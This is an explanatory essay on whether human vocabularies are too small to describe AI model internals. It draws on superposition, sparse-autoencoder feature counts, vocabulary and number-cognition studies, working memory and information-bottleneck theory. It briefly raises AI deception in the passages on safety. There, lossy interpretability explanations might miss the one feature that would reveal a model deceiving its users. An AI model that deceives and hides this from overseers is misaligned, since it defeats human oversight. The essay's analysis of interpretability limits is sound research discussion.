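# Are human vocabularies too small to understand AI models, and what is lost when machine representations are put in human terms?

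## What is the argument that people have too few words to understand AI?

A large language model is a program that reads text and writes more of it. Its developers design how it learns but do not specify what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*). What it learns is stored in billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers do, and researchers describe most of their findings in words. A researcher finds a pattern inside a model, looks at the texts in which it appears, and gives it a label such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "errors in code".

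Researchers label the patterns they find inside AI models with words from human languages. A person knows tens of thousands of words, but researchers have extracted millions of distinct patterns from single models. If models really draw that many distinctions, people may lack the vocabulary to follow what goes on inside them, however good the tools become. Much of the interest in explaining models in words comes from AI safety, where researchers hope to use the explanations to find out, for example, whether a model is deceiving its users. Too small a vocabulary might therefore weaken safeguards that depend on these explanations.

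### The argument in steps

The worry can take the form of three premises and two conclusions.

1. People think and communicate with a limited stock of words.
2. AI models represent far more distinctions than that stock has words.
3. An explanation of a model has to end in words that people know, or it explains nothing to them.
4. So the explanation must drop detail: it must treat as alike some states that the model treats as different.
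5. Some of the dropped detail may matter to what the model does.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published a version that rests on the sizes of the two stocks. The closest published position is in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), which starts from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. That could be true even if both had the same number of concepts. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a later blog post on the same line of work, is blunter and calls human languages as they now exist "not up to the challenge", but the reason it gives is the complexity of what models derive from their training, rather than a count of words or concepts.

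An obvious problem with the counting version of the argument is that people understand kitchens, even though a kitchen has far more distinguishable states than English has words. The argument is still worth considering because its numbers make the worry vivid. Whether AI models differ from kitchens in a way that saves the argument depends partly on what those numbers measure.

### How many words a person knows

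In *How Many Words Do We Know?*, Brysbaert, Stevens and colleagues (2016) estimated that an average 20-year-old native speaker of American English knows 42,000 lemmas, the best-documented figure for English. A lemma is roughly a dictionary headword, so "display", "displays", "displayed" and "displaying" count as one. Names of people and places do not count. The estimates for 20-year-olds range from about 27,000 lemmas at the fifth percentile to about 52,000 at the ninety-fifth. People keep learning about one new lemma every two days, so the median 60-year-old knows about 48,000.

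To make the estimate, the researchers compiled a list of 61,800 lemmas that a non-specialist might want to know. Each participant saw a random 67 of these, mixed with 33 invented words, and ticked the ones they knew. To correct for guessing, the researchers subtracted the share of invented words a participant ticked from the share of real ones. More than 220,000 people took part. The median 20-year-old scored 68%, or about 42,000 of the 61,800 lemmas.

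In this method, "knowing" a word meant ticking it. Brysbaert and colleagues say that such knowledge can be as shallow as knowing that the word exists, and they estimate that people can use less than half the words they recognise. The method also meant that nobody could score above the length of the list. The researchers doubt that a longer English list would change much, but they also report a German study in which people knew 73,000 of 117,000 lemmas. They could only partly explain the difference from English by the German habit of writing compounds as single words. *Prevalence norms for 40,777 Catalan words*, which used a shorter list, gives about 22,000 words at age 18 and over 28,000 at 75.

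The figure depends even more on what counts as a word. If related words such as "help" and "helplessly" are counted as one family, the average 20-year-old knows only 11,100 families. Including phrases whose meaning does not follow from their parts, like "kick the bucket", raises the count. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* cites an estimate of 25,000 idioms for the average adult and uses a round figure of 40,000 for words and idioms together. It is safe to say "tens of thousands", but any more precise figure depends on choices that have little to do with AI.

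English also isn't limited to the words one person knows, and speakers coin new ones all the time. Brysbaert and colleagues cite a collection of about a trillion words of English from the web that contained 13.6 million different word forms, with no sign that the growth was levelling off. Many of those forms are strings that no native speaker would accept as English, but even after the list is cleaned, it keeps growing as more text is added.

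### What a model has in place of words

A language model does not take in words as such. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed inventory, each a whole word or a piece of one. A common word like "the" will normally be one token, while a rare one like "zymurgy" may come out as several. The model writes in the same units. Because pieces can combine, a model can handle a word that appeared nowhere in its training text, so the size of the inventory is a poor guide even to the number of words it can use. (Linguists also speak of tokens, but they mean the running words of a text: "the cat on the roof" has five.)

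A language model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which adds to its values. An activation is the list at one point in this process. It has a fixed length, called its number of dimensions, and can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many axes. A list of two numbers would be an arrow on a sheet of paper, but working language models use hundreds or thousands of numbers. The same token produces different activations in different contexts. For example, "bank" may be the same token in a sentence about loans and a sentence about rivers, but the model can distinguish the two uses by their activations.

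A feature is a direction or pattern in activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, meaning a reusable way of grouping cases. If a model has a feature for French text, its activations should point further along a certain direction when the text is in French. Researchers report counts of features but do not fully agree on what qualifies as one. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as properties that people can understand. They decided against it because they wanted the word to cover cases where, for example, a network that predicts how proteins fold might pick up a chemical structure that no one understands at first. Barez and colleagues accept that there can be concepts humans cannot describe, but they use "feature" only for representations of concepts that people can interpret.

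The argument depends on the broader definition, in which a feature may or may not make sense to people. The narrower definition excludes any feature that people can't put into words, which would rule out the argument from the start.

### Three features in two dimensions

One might expect a list of two numbers to have room for two features, one for each axis. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colours to show how it can hold three. Draw three arrows of length 1 from the centre of a sheet of paper, 120 degrees apart:

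- red points to (1, 0)
- green points to (−1/2, √3/2)
- blue points to (−1/2, −√3/2)

We store a colour by scaling each arrow by the amount of the colour it represents, then adding the arrows. The sum is the activation. To read the colour back, we score the activation against each of the three directions by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products, then set negative scores to zero.

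For example, pure red scores 1 for red, −1/2 for green and −1/2 for blue. The negative scores are interference, a false signal that arises because the arrows are not at right angles. Setting them to zero leaves the right answer. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, note that recovery in this arrangement is exact for a feature of any strength, as long as no other feature is active.

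The simple readout is less accurate when two colours are active. Full red plus full green scores 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the readout gives the right colours at half their strength. With full red and a faint green of 0.2, green scores −0.3, and setting negative scores to zero removes it from the readout. The activation still contains the green, though. If at most two colours are ever active, each point on the paper corresponds to exactly one mixture, so a better readout could recover the green. Failing to find a feature therefore does not show that it is absent.

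When all three colours are active, no readout can recover the amount of each. Equal amounts of red, green and blue cancel out, so they land on (0, 0), the same point as no colour at all. Adding equal amounts of all three to any colour therefore doesn't move its point. Ivanitskiy and colleagues give the example of a dark red, with amounts (1/3, 0, 0), and a medium salmon, with amounts (1, 2/3, 2/3), which both land on (1/3, 0).

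This arrangement, in which a model holds more features than it has dimensions, is called superposition. It works well when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once, because they then rarely collide. Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn to do this on their own. They trained networks to compress five features into two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

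A space of n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n. A model with a few thousand dimensions could therefore in principle hold millions of features, though Barez and colleagues still class such superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Superposition would explain why single neurons in these models often respond to several unrelated things, but neurons can also do this in a network with no more features than neurons.

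### Why the counts do not line up

The number that makes the argument striking comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024), which studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that the AI company Anthropic had released two months earlier. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. They built three dictionaries for the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features.

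The largest dictionary has 34 million features, or about 800 for each of the 42,000 words that an average young American knows. This ratio does not measure a gap between minds and models, because it depends heavily on how the features and words are counted. The researchers chose the dictionary sizes before training, and about 65% of the features in the largest dictionary stayed inactive over a sample of ten million tokens, which leaves some 12 million in use. The ratio ranges from 20 to 1, using the smallest dictionary and a reader with a large vocabulary, to 3,000 to 1, using the largest dictionary and counting word families, a 150-fold difference.

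The counts also measure different things. A vocabulary score is the number of items on a list that a person recognises. The number of tokens depends on how engineers chose to split text. A feature dictionary holds candidate directions, and Shi and colleagues warn that the ratio of features to dimensions doesn't determine how many features can be read back or how much information they carry. The vocabulary test also excludes names, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which has its own feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary.

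Words and features can also be combined. Ivanitskiy and colleagues distinguish the number of features from the far larger number of patterns in which features can be active. With three colour features, of which at most two can be active at once, there are seven patterns: none, three single colours and three pairs. Words likewise combine into far more sentences than there are words. Comparing the number of features with the number of words, while ignoring sentences, therefore doesn't show whether a model can represent more than people can express.

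A vocabulary of 42,000 words yields about 1.8 billion two-word names, fifty times the number of features in the largest dictionary, so there are enough labels. The difficulty is listing all the features that are active. Templeton and colleagues report only that the average was fewer than 300 per token. Listing them by two-word names could take up to about 600 words for one token at one layer, without saying how strongly each feature was active or what the model did with it. A full account of a single paragraph of output could fill a book, and few people who read it would understand how the model produced the paragraph.

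Hewitt and colleagues accept a similar point when they answer the objection that existing words are enough. They grant that ordinary language may be able to describe any concept, though the description might be long and cumbersome. This suggests a better premise than small vocabularies, which is that people have limited time and attention. An explanation they can use has to be short, and a short explanation of a large state leaves things out. The argument still works with this premise, but it hardly depends on how many words people know.

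### Three claims to test

The argument runs together three claims that could each be true or false without the others.

The claim about missing words is the psychological claim that a person who has no word for something cannot understand it, or at least finds it much harder to understand. Vocabulary tests cannot show whether this is true, because they measure only which words people recognise and not what people can understand without a word for it. Most people, for example, can tell hundreds of faces apart but could describe few of the differences.

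The claim that compression must lose something is about descriptions, and it would apply however large the reader's vocabulary was. A short summary will nearly always fail to recover every number in an activation, but it may be enough for a narrower aim. Someone who only wants to know whether a point on the colour sheet contains more red than green can discard one of its two dimensions and still get the right answer every time, even for colours that the full activation does not distinguish.

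The argument also includes the claim that this loss harms oversight, the work of people who check what AI systems do and step in when something goes wrong. The size of the loss does not establish that harm. An explanation could leave out most of what a model represents and still contain everything an overseer needs, or it could leave out almost nothing except the one feature that would have revealed a deception.

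## Does lacking a word for something stop people from understanding it?

Someone who has no word for a thing might be unable to think about it at all. Or they might be able to think about it but find it harder to remember, combine with other ideas or explain to others. The missing word might also make no difference, because words only name concepts that people already have. If thought requires words, people can't understand a feature of an AI model that has no name. If words merely help, people can understand such a feature with extra effort, and the amount of effort matters.

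Thought does not always require words. In *Words do not just label concepts*, Rissman and Lupyan (2024) review earlier work showing that infants of three to four months can already sort horses from cats. They also note that speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese sort pictures of household containers in similar ways, although the three languages name containers very differently. Labels may still change how people form a category. According to *Categorization in infancy*, infants form new categories with or without labels, but they attend to what the examples share when labels are present and to how the examples vary when they are not.

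A more careful version says that some particular concepts require words. The best candidate is exact number.

### Exact quantities without number words

The Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people of the Brazilian Amazon, speak a language without exact number words. When the psychologist Peter Gordon tested a few of them for a 2004 paper, they made mistakes even when they only had to lay out as many objects as were in a row in front of them. Their mistakes grew as the row got longer. Perhaps people without number words have no idea of exact quantity, and do not grasp that adding one object to a large set changes how many there are.

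In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) repeated the tests with more people and a more uniform procedure. They first asked six speakers how many spools of thread there were as they increased the number from one to ten. All six used the word *hói* for a single spool. But when the experimenters started with ten spools and took them away, speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word probably means something closer to "few" than "one", and the language seems to have no word even for one.

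Fourteen adults, most of the adult population of one village, then tried a series of matching tasks. An experimenter put out some spools, and the participant tried to put out the same number of balloons in a line. (Only nine people did the last task in the table.)

| Task | What the participant had to match | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | An evenly spaced line of spools | 54 of 56 |
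| Uneven | A line of spools in irregular groups | 50 of 56 |
| Orthogonal | A line of spools stretching away from the participant | 24 of 56 |
| Hidden | A line of spools behind a folder | 24 of 56 |
| Nuts in a can | Spools dropped one by one into an opaque cup | 12 of 36 |

When the Pirahã participants could put a balloon beside each spool, they were nearly always right. When the line of spools stretched away from them, they did no better than when the spools were hidden. The spools were still in view, so forgetting can't fully explain their errors. Participants had to transfer the quantity from one place to another, either by counting or by ticking off items with their eyes or fingers. The Pirahã had no words for counting and, according to Frank and colleagues, no practice with the other methods, so they seem to have estimated. For a set of eight spools, the standard deviation of their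 answers would be between one and two balloons.

The participants had no word for "one", but they understood that one extra balloon spoils a match. It is less clear whether they could think "exactly seven". They could put a balloon next to each spool without thinking about the total, and Frank and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of people representing the exact size of a large set.

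Frank, Fedorenko and Gibson (2008) report in *Language as a Cognitive Technology* that English speakers perform much like the Pirahã when something keeps them from counting. This suggests that number words help people while they are using them, but that years of use do not change their sense of quantity.

Other well-known number researchers doubted the Pirahã study when it came out. Cognition and Culture's *The debate over maths in the Amazon* mentions that Stanislas Dehaene expressed disbelief and Elizabeth Spelke worried about experimental bias. The study's results also conflict with Gordon's. Frank and colleagues suspect that his materials explain the difference, because he used AA batteries on an uneven surface, and a longer row of batteries has more chances to roll.

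Caleb Everett and Keren Madora ran the one-to-one task a third time for *Quantity Recognition Among Speakers of an Anumeric Language* (2012) and again saw errors with quantities above three. They suspected that the villagers in Frank's study had done well because Madora had earlier given lessons there with invented number words. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, which compares the three studies, also describes language as enhancing people's ability to recognize quantities above three exactly.

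If Everett and Madora are right, the claim that thought requires words has one good example to support it. But the limit would apply to people who haven't learned number words. People can learn them, and at some point in the past nobody had any.

### Two words for blue

Russian speakers have to choose between *goluboy* for lighter blues and *siniy* for darker ones, while English speakers can call them all "blue". Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues used this difference to test whether words affect how fast people tell colours apart (*Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, 2007). Participants saw three blue squares and picked which of the lower two matched the one on top. Russian speakers answered faster when the lower two colours had different Russian names than when they had the same one. English speakers showed no such advantage.

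The Russian speakers also did the task while keeping something else in mind. Their advantage disappeared when the extra task was verbal but remained when it was spatial. The effect was also larger for colours that were hard to tell apart.

BioEd Online's *Seeing blues* quotes a sceptic, Brown, who asks whether Russians might have a word for light blue because they see it as distinct, rather than the other way round. The verbal task provides some evidence against this. If Russian speakers just saw blues differently, a verbal task would probably not remove the difference when a spatial one did not. They seem to have been silently naming the colours as they worked.

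Silent naming may not be the full explanation, though. Greek also has two words for blue, and Thierry, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Unconscious effects of language-specific terminology on preattentive color perception*, found that Greek speakers had stronger and faster brain responses to the difference between light and dark blue, even before they paid attention to it. That would mean words affect perception more deeply than Frank and colleagues think. They read the colour research as showing that language leaves the underlying perception unchanged and adds a second way to encode what people see.

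On either account, the effect is on how quickly people distinguish two blues. English speakers can also tell the colours apart, and can call the lighter one "light blue".

### Names for aliens and fish

People who speak different languages also differ in culture, schooling and much else. Experimenters can avoid this problem by inventing categories and teaching the categories' names to only some of the learners.

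In *Language Is Not Just for Talking*, Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland (2007) asked American students to imagine exploring a planet with two kinds of alien, one to approach and one to avoid. The kinds differed slightly in the shape of the head and base. On each of 144 trials, students saw one of 16 aliens and moved towards it or away, and a bell or buzzer indicated whether they had chosen correctly. Some students then saw or heard the name of the alien's kind, "leebish" or "grecious". The name was redundant because the sound had already showed which kind it was, but these students still learned the categories faster than students who got no names. Other students saw each alien move up or down to show where it lived, which was just as redundant, and this did not speed up their learning.

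Later evidence for the result is mixed. Kaicher (2025), in *Replication of 'Language is not Just for Talking'*, reran the second of the two original experiments online with 76 adults in four groups of 19. Learners with labels did not improve faster than those without. Those who heard the labels were right about 8.5 percentage points more often than those who read them, but the two label groups together did no better than the two groups without labels.

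Kaicher calls this a partial replication because accuracy differed among the four groups. But the analysis treated each person's nine scores, one per block of trials, as if they came from nine separate people. This makes differences between groups, including that one, look more certain than they are. It also makes differences in learning speed harder to detect, so the failure to find one is not decisive. The comparison of labels with no labels is stronger evidence, because it showed no significant overall difference (p = 0.30) even though the analysis made group differences easier to find. FORRT's *Language is not Just for Talking*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2026 replication by Kaicher and colleagues as failed.

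Versions of the experiment that used fish have given more support to the idea that labels help. In Werner's conference abstract *The facilitating effect of redundant linguistic labels on concept formation*, learners who heard that a fish was a "Libach" or a "Wonter" did better than learners without labels in two experiments, and were still ahead a day later. Werner, Braun and colleagues, in *The special role of verbal labels in concept formation*, again found an advantage during training, but only a tendency towards one in the test that followed. Scott, Foley and Bozic (2025), in *Labelling and iconicity facilitate visual categorisation and discrimination*, report a benefit from labels with a new set of aliens.

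Labels could also help with some categories and hurt with others. In the computer model of *Linguistic Overhypotheses in Category Learning*, a label leads the learner to expect a certain kind of category, which speeds up learning when the category is of that kind and slows it down when it isn't. This could explain why the experiments disagree, though nobody seems to have shown that it does. For now, the benefit of a redundant label looks real in some settings but too fragile to support a strong conclusion.

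### How much people can hold in mind

One plausible reason a word helps, even if people can form the concept without it, is that they can keep very little in mind at once.

Working memory holds what someone is thinking about at the moment. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory*, the psychologist Nelson Cowan (2001) reviewed experiments that stopped people from rehearsing or regrouping what they had to remember. He estimated that young adults can hold about four chunks, usually between three and five. George Miller's more famous 1956 estimate of "seven, plus or minus two" came from tasks in which people could rehearse or regroup the items. Some researchers now think of working memory as a resource that people spread more thinly over more items, rather than as a fixed number of slots. On both views, performance gets worse quickly as the number of items grows.

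A chunk is a group of items that a person has learned to treat as one. The letters B, B, C, N, A, S, A, W, H, O are ten items to someone who doesn't recognize the abbreviations, and three to someone who knows the BBC, NASA and the WHO. A familiar word similarly lets someone hold a complicated idea in mind as one item.

Remembering items is easier than working out how they relate to each other. *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (Halford, Baker and colleagues, 2005) studied this harder task using graphs of statistical interactions. Suppose people prefer fresh cake to frozen, and the preference is stronger for chocolate cake than for carrot cake. That is a two-way interaction, because the effect of freshness depends on flavour. If this dependence itself changes with whether the cake has icing, the interaction is three-way, and so on. The researchers chose these problems because they are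 difficult to split into smaller ones, so a reader has to consider all the variables together.

Their participants had experience with graphs of this kind. Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and with five-way interactions people did no better than chance. Halford and colleagues concluded that people can process relations among at most about four variables at once. The study used one type of problem and a small group of people, and the match with Cowan's four may be a coincidence, since storing items and relating variables are different tasks. But the result suggests that people can fail to follow an explanation even when they know every word in it.

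Experts seem to get round the limit by building bigger chunks. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly on the first attempt, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master's advantage vanished, though later studies found that strong players keep a small one. The master recognised familiar groups of pieces rather than having a better memory for pieces in general.

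*Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes an even more extreme case, a student known as S.F. With about 230 hours of practice, he increased his memory span from an ordinary seven digits to 79. He was a keen runner and remembered groups of digits as running times, so 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, a near-record mile. When the experimenters switched from digits to consonants, his span dropped to about six.

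Chunks therefore let people hold much more in mind at once, but only for material they have studied. Reasoning about the parts of a chunk also requires unpacking it. A driver who thinks about speed handles one quantity instead of two, distance and time. To work out what happens if the same journey takes twice as long, the driver has to think about distance and time separately, and each counts toward the limit again.

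### Replacing a word with a phrase

When people lack a word for something, they can combine the words they have. English has no single word for a left-handed violinist, but people easily understand what one is. A vocabulary of 42,000 words allows 1.8 billion two-word names and some 74 trillion three-word names.

This reply refutes the idea that a vocabulary of 42,000 words allows only 42,000 thoughts. But the 1.8 billion figure is a poor measure of what people can express, because it counts names, not meanings. Most pairs, such as "kettle although", describe nothing. They could serve as code names, but people would have to learn each one from examples or an explanation, just like a new word. People can understand a phrase like "left-handed violinist" without being taught it, but only because they already have both concepts and can see how they fit together.

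Even when a phrase explains itself, people have to hold it in mind whenever they use it. Take the sentence "The bank sold the mortgage before the borrower defaulted." Without the words "mortgage" and "defaulted", it becomes something like "The bank sold its right to get back the money it had lent on a house, which it could take if the repayments stopped, before the person who had borrowed the money stopped making the repayments." The meaning is much the same, and a patient reader can follow it. But a page about the 2008 financial crisis in this style would be tedious to read, and it would be even harder to work out from it why the crisis happened.

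As a rough illustration, suppose an explanation relates four concepts, about the most that Halford's participants could manage. If each concept has a familiar name, the reader has four chunks to hold in mind. If each needs a four-part phrase that the reader has never put together before, the reader has sixteen chunks to hold and must build the four concepts before relating them.

In *Finding categories through words* (2020), Zettersten and Lupyan tested something close to this comparison in much simpler conditions. They asked whether people learn a category faster when its features are easy to name. Using almost three million answers from an online survey, they measured how easy each colour is to name by the chance that two randomly picked answers for it agree. If six people call a colour "red" and four call it "pink", that chance is (6 × 5 + 4 × 3) / (10 × 9), or about 0.47.

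In the first experiment, 50 people learned to sort circles of three colours into categories. One of the colours always indicated the category. Half the participants saw colours that were easy to name, with blue in one category and orange in the other. The other half saw colours that people in the survey found hard to name, though on average the colours within a circle were about as easy to tell apart as in the first group. People with the nameable colours learned better, by about one standard deviation (d = 1.01). Across all seven experiments, which used colours and shapes and had 465 participants, the effect ranged from 0.46 to 1.12.

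The smallest effect came from what may be the cleanest test, in which both groups saw the same shapes and only the rotation differed. Its 95% interval, from 0.09 to 0.83, excludes zero but includes very small effects. Differences between the stimuli other than their names may therefore explain part of the larger effects, but the names still seem to have some effect.

Participants who saw the hard-to-name colours could presumably have used phrases, but Zettersten and Lupyan suggest that phrases make worse hypotheses. It is easier to ask oneself whether a category is about redness than whether it is about "that pinkish-purplish color". The experiments show slower learning, though, which doesn't mean that people can't understand pinkish purple.

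A short, exact phrase can bring different examples to mind than a word with the same meaning. Rissman and Lupyan describe earlier experiments in which people drew more typical triangles when asked for a "triangle" than when asked for a "three sided polygon". In their own study, they asked English speakers to list members of a category after seeing its name, some examples or a definition. People who saw the name listed more typical members, though the effect varied by category and was larger for appetizers than for animals. These are differences in what comes to mind first, and they don't show that the people who saw a definition misunderstood the category.

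Cumbersome phrases can also become easier to use. People who use a phrase often begin to treat it as a chunk, and they usually shorten it, as when "sport utility vehicle" became "SUV". Writing helps too. With a pencil, a ten-year-old can multiply numbers that few adults can multiply in their heads, because the paper holds the intermediate results. This works for any problem that can be split into steps, but less well for problems like Halford's, where everything depends on everything else. The composition reply is therefore right about what people can eventually express, but it overstates how much they can follow on a first reading.

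### Which claim the evidence favours

People can form concepts without having words for them, but the evidence suggests that a short name makes a concept easier to remember, apply in new situations and use in forming other concepts.

Some psychologists think that words do little more than label what people already have in mind. Li and Gleitman wrote in 2002 that linguistic categories are "more-or-less straightforward mappings from a preexisting conceptual space". This view fits the findings on infants and household containers. It fits the Pirahã results less well, because people who could match a line of spools beside their balloons lost track of the same quantities when the line pointed away from them. It also doesn't explain why nameable shapes are easier to learn about. The benefit of having a word varies a lot. Without number words, the Pirahã failed some matches, while having separate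 words for light and dark blue made Russian speakers only slightly faster at telling the shades apart. Redundant labels may sometimes give no benefit.

The view that thought requires words is right at most about exact numbers above three, and only if Everett and Madora's results hold up against Frank's. People can relate only a handful of chunks at one time, and this limits their understanding of AI models much more than their vocabulary of 42,000 words does. New words ease that limit only once people have learned them well.

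In all of these experiments, the researchers had a word for every concept they tested, or could at least describe it, since otherwise they could not have designed the test. The experiments can therefore show that people manage without a word that someone else has, but not whether there are concepts that no person could ever understand.

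## Can a detailed state be described with fewer concepts without losing anything?

People can relate only about four chunks of information at a time, so an explanation of an AI model has to be far smaller than the state it explains. Making it smaller requires coarse-graining, or replacing a detailed description with one that treats many different states as the same. Whether this loses anything depends on what the description is for.

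### Why the full state cannot come back

Suppose a machine has eight possible states and an observer has only four labels for them. At least two states must share a label, so someone who hears that label can't tell which of them the machine is in. A description is lossless if people can recover the original from it exactly and lossy otherwise, so any assignment of four labels to eight states is lossy.

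Information theory measures the shortfall in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of eight equally likely states takes three bits, and four labels carry at most two. *The deterministic information bottleneck* (2016) gives the general rule. The information that a description T carries about a state X can't exceed the logarithm of the number of available descriptions:

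I(X;T) ≤ log |T|

A lossless description needs labels only for the states that actually occur. If the machine never enters four of its eight states, four labels are enough. Lossless file compression relies on something similar, because the files people store are a tiny and fairly predictable part of all possible files.

So the argument about small vocabularies is right that an explanation must drop detail if the model can be in more states than the explanation can distinguish. But people rarely want the whole state. Someone who flips a coin 100 times to find out whether it is biased could get any of about 10³⁰ sequences, but only 101 totals of heads. The total leaves out the order of the flips, but if the flips are independent, the order contains no information about the bias, so the total is as good as the full record for this purpose. Statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

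### Three states or two

Merging states can also be harmless in a system that changes over time. Suppose a machine has three states, A1, A2 and B. Each minute, it moves to B with probability 0.3 from either A1 or A2, and otherwise remains in A1 or A2. Someone who only wants to know when the machine will reach B can merge A1 and A2 into a single state, A. The chance of moving from A to B is always 0.3 per minute, whichever of the two the machine is in, so the two-state description gives the same probability of reaching B by any given time as the three-state one.

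A merge like this is exact if all the states in a group have the same total probability of moving to each of the other groups, even if they differ in other ways. Probability theorists call a process that meets this condition lumpable.

If A2 instead leads to B with probability 0.5, and the machine otherwise stays where it is, no single probability of moving from A to B is correct. If the machine is equally likely to start in A1 or A2, its chance of moving to B in the first minute is 0.4, which is right on average but wrong for both states. A machine that is still in A after a minute is more likely to be in A1, because machines leave A2 faster. Its chance of moving to B is therefore 0.38 in the second minute and 0.37 in the third, and it approaches 0.3 the longer the machine stays in A.

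The error may still be acceptable, depending on what B means. At the start, it takes one bit to record whether the machine is in A1 or A2, and that bit provides only about 0.03 bits of information about whether B comes next. Few people would bother to keep track if B means that the machine needs oil, but the difference between a probability of 0.3 and 0.5 is worth knowing if B is an explosion.

### How short a description can be

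Details can rarely be merged without any loss. According to *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023), most probability distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic, so a much shorter description usually loses some information.

Rate-distortion theory works out how much. It requires a distortion measure, d(x,t), which is a number for how bad it is to use description t when the state is really x. The rate is the number of bits the description carries about the state. The rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion within a limit D:

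R(D) = min I(X;T), over all descriptions with average distortion of at most D

For example, a perfect record of a long series of fair coin flips takes one bit per flip. If one flip in ten may be recorded wrongly, 0.53 bits per flip is enough, which nearly halves the length of the record.

The theory doesn't determine which errors matter. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) point out in *The information bottleneck method* that choosing a distortion measure means choosing which features of the state are relevant, and that the right measure is rarely known. This is a serious problem for AI models. One could score a description of an activation by how far its numbers are from the real ones, but a small error in one direction might change the model's answer while a large error in another changes nothing.

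Tishby and colleagues proposed choosing a second variable, Y, that the description should be informative about, and letting Y determine which errors matter. In their example, a transcript of speech contains orders of magnitude less information than a recording but keeps all the words. The transcript is an excellent description if Y is the words, but a poor one if Y is the speaker's identity.

In this method, known as the information bottleneck, the best description T of a state X is the one that minimises

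I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

The first term is the number of bits the description carries about the state, and the second is the number it carries about Y. The number β sets how many bits about the state one bit about Y is worth. When β is zero, the best description gives every state the same label. As β grows, the best description becomes more detailed, but it can't contain more information about Y than the state does.

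In the three-state machine, X could be whether the machine starts in A1 or A2, and Y whether it moves to B next. If the probability of moving to B is 0.3 from both states, the distinction between A1 and A2 carries no information about Y, so no value of β justifies keeping it. If the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.5, keeping the distinction requires one bit and provides 0.03 bits of information about Y. If the only options are to keep or drop it, keeping it is better only when β is above about 33.

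The idea of grouping states by what they predict has several origins. In *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2000) connect the bottleneck method to computational mechanics, an approach to inferring optimal models, and to Salmon's statistical relevance basis.

### How languages compress colours

Colour words are a good test of how well ordinary vocabularies compress, because people can distinguish far more colours than they have common names for. *Efficient compression in color naming and its evolution* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) applied the information bottleneck to 110 languages of non-industrialised societies, plus English, using the names native speakers gave to each of 330 coloured chips.

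In their model, a speaker has a colour in mind and says one word, which a listener uses to guess the colour. The speaker's idea of the colour is slightly imprecise, since people can't tell very similar shades apart. The complexity of a naming system is the number of bits the word carries about the speaker's idea, and its accuracy is the number of bits the word gives the listener about the colour itself. A language with one word for all colours would have a value of zero for both, while a language that lost nothing would need a separate word for each of the 330 chips.

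The researchers calculated the best possible trade-offs between these extremes and measured how far each language was from them. *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, a workshop paper by the same team (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018), reports that languages were on average only 0.18 bits from the optimum, with a standard deviation of 0.07. An ideal naming system of the same complexity would give the listener about 0.18 bits more information. An alternative account, which measures complexity by the number of common colour terms, put languages 0.70 bits from its own optimum.

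To check whether almost any sensible way of naming colours would do well on this test, Zaslavsky and colleagues made 39 variants of each language by shifting all its colour names around the range of hues by the same amount. In 93% of the languages, the real system achieved a better trade-off than every variant. The study's estimate of how often people need to talk about each colour is weaker, because the researchers derived it from the naming data. They reduced the risk of circularity by testing the model on languages they had left out of the estimate.

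*Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* (Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues, 2022) replicated the model, and *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extended the approach beyond colour. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to communicate with each other in a colour-discrimination game. The networks developed colour names about as efficient as those of human languages. This efficiency depended on the networks communicating in discrete symbols, which suggests that it comes from having to use words rather than from anything specific to human biology.

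All of these languages lose some information, but little more than the minimum for systems of colour names as simple as theirs, so a small vocabulary can still be a very good one.

The result only covers descriptions of colours as people see them, for human purposes. Human languages have had a long time to adapt to those purposes. English did not develop to describe a language model's activations, so there is no similar reason to expect it to be close to optimal for describing them.

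### When someone intervenes

A description can predict a system perfectly and still mislead people who try to change it. Suppose again that A1 and A2 both lead to B with probability 0.3, but A1 does so because of a leaking valve and A2 because of a worn fuse. The merged state A gives the right probability of B until someone replaces the fuse. After that, A2 never leads to B, while A1 still does 30% of the time. The merged description can't predict the effect of the repair because it doesn't distinguish A1 from A2.

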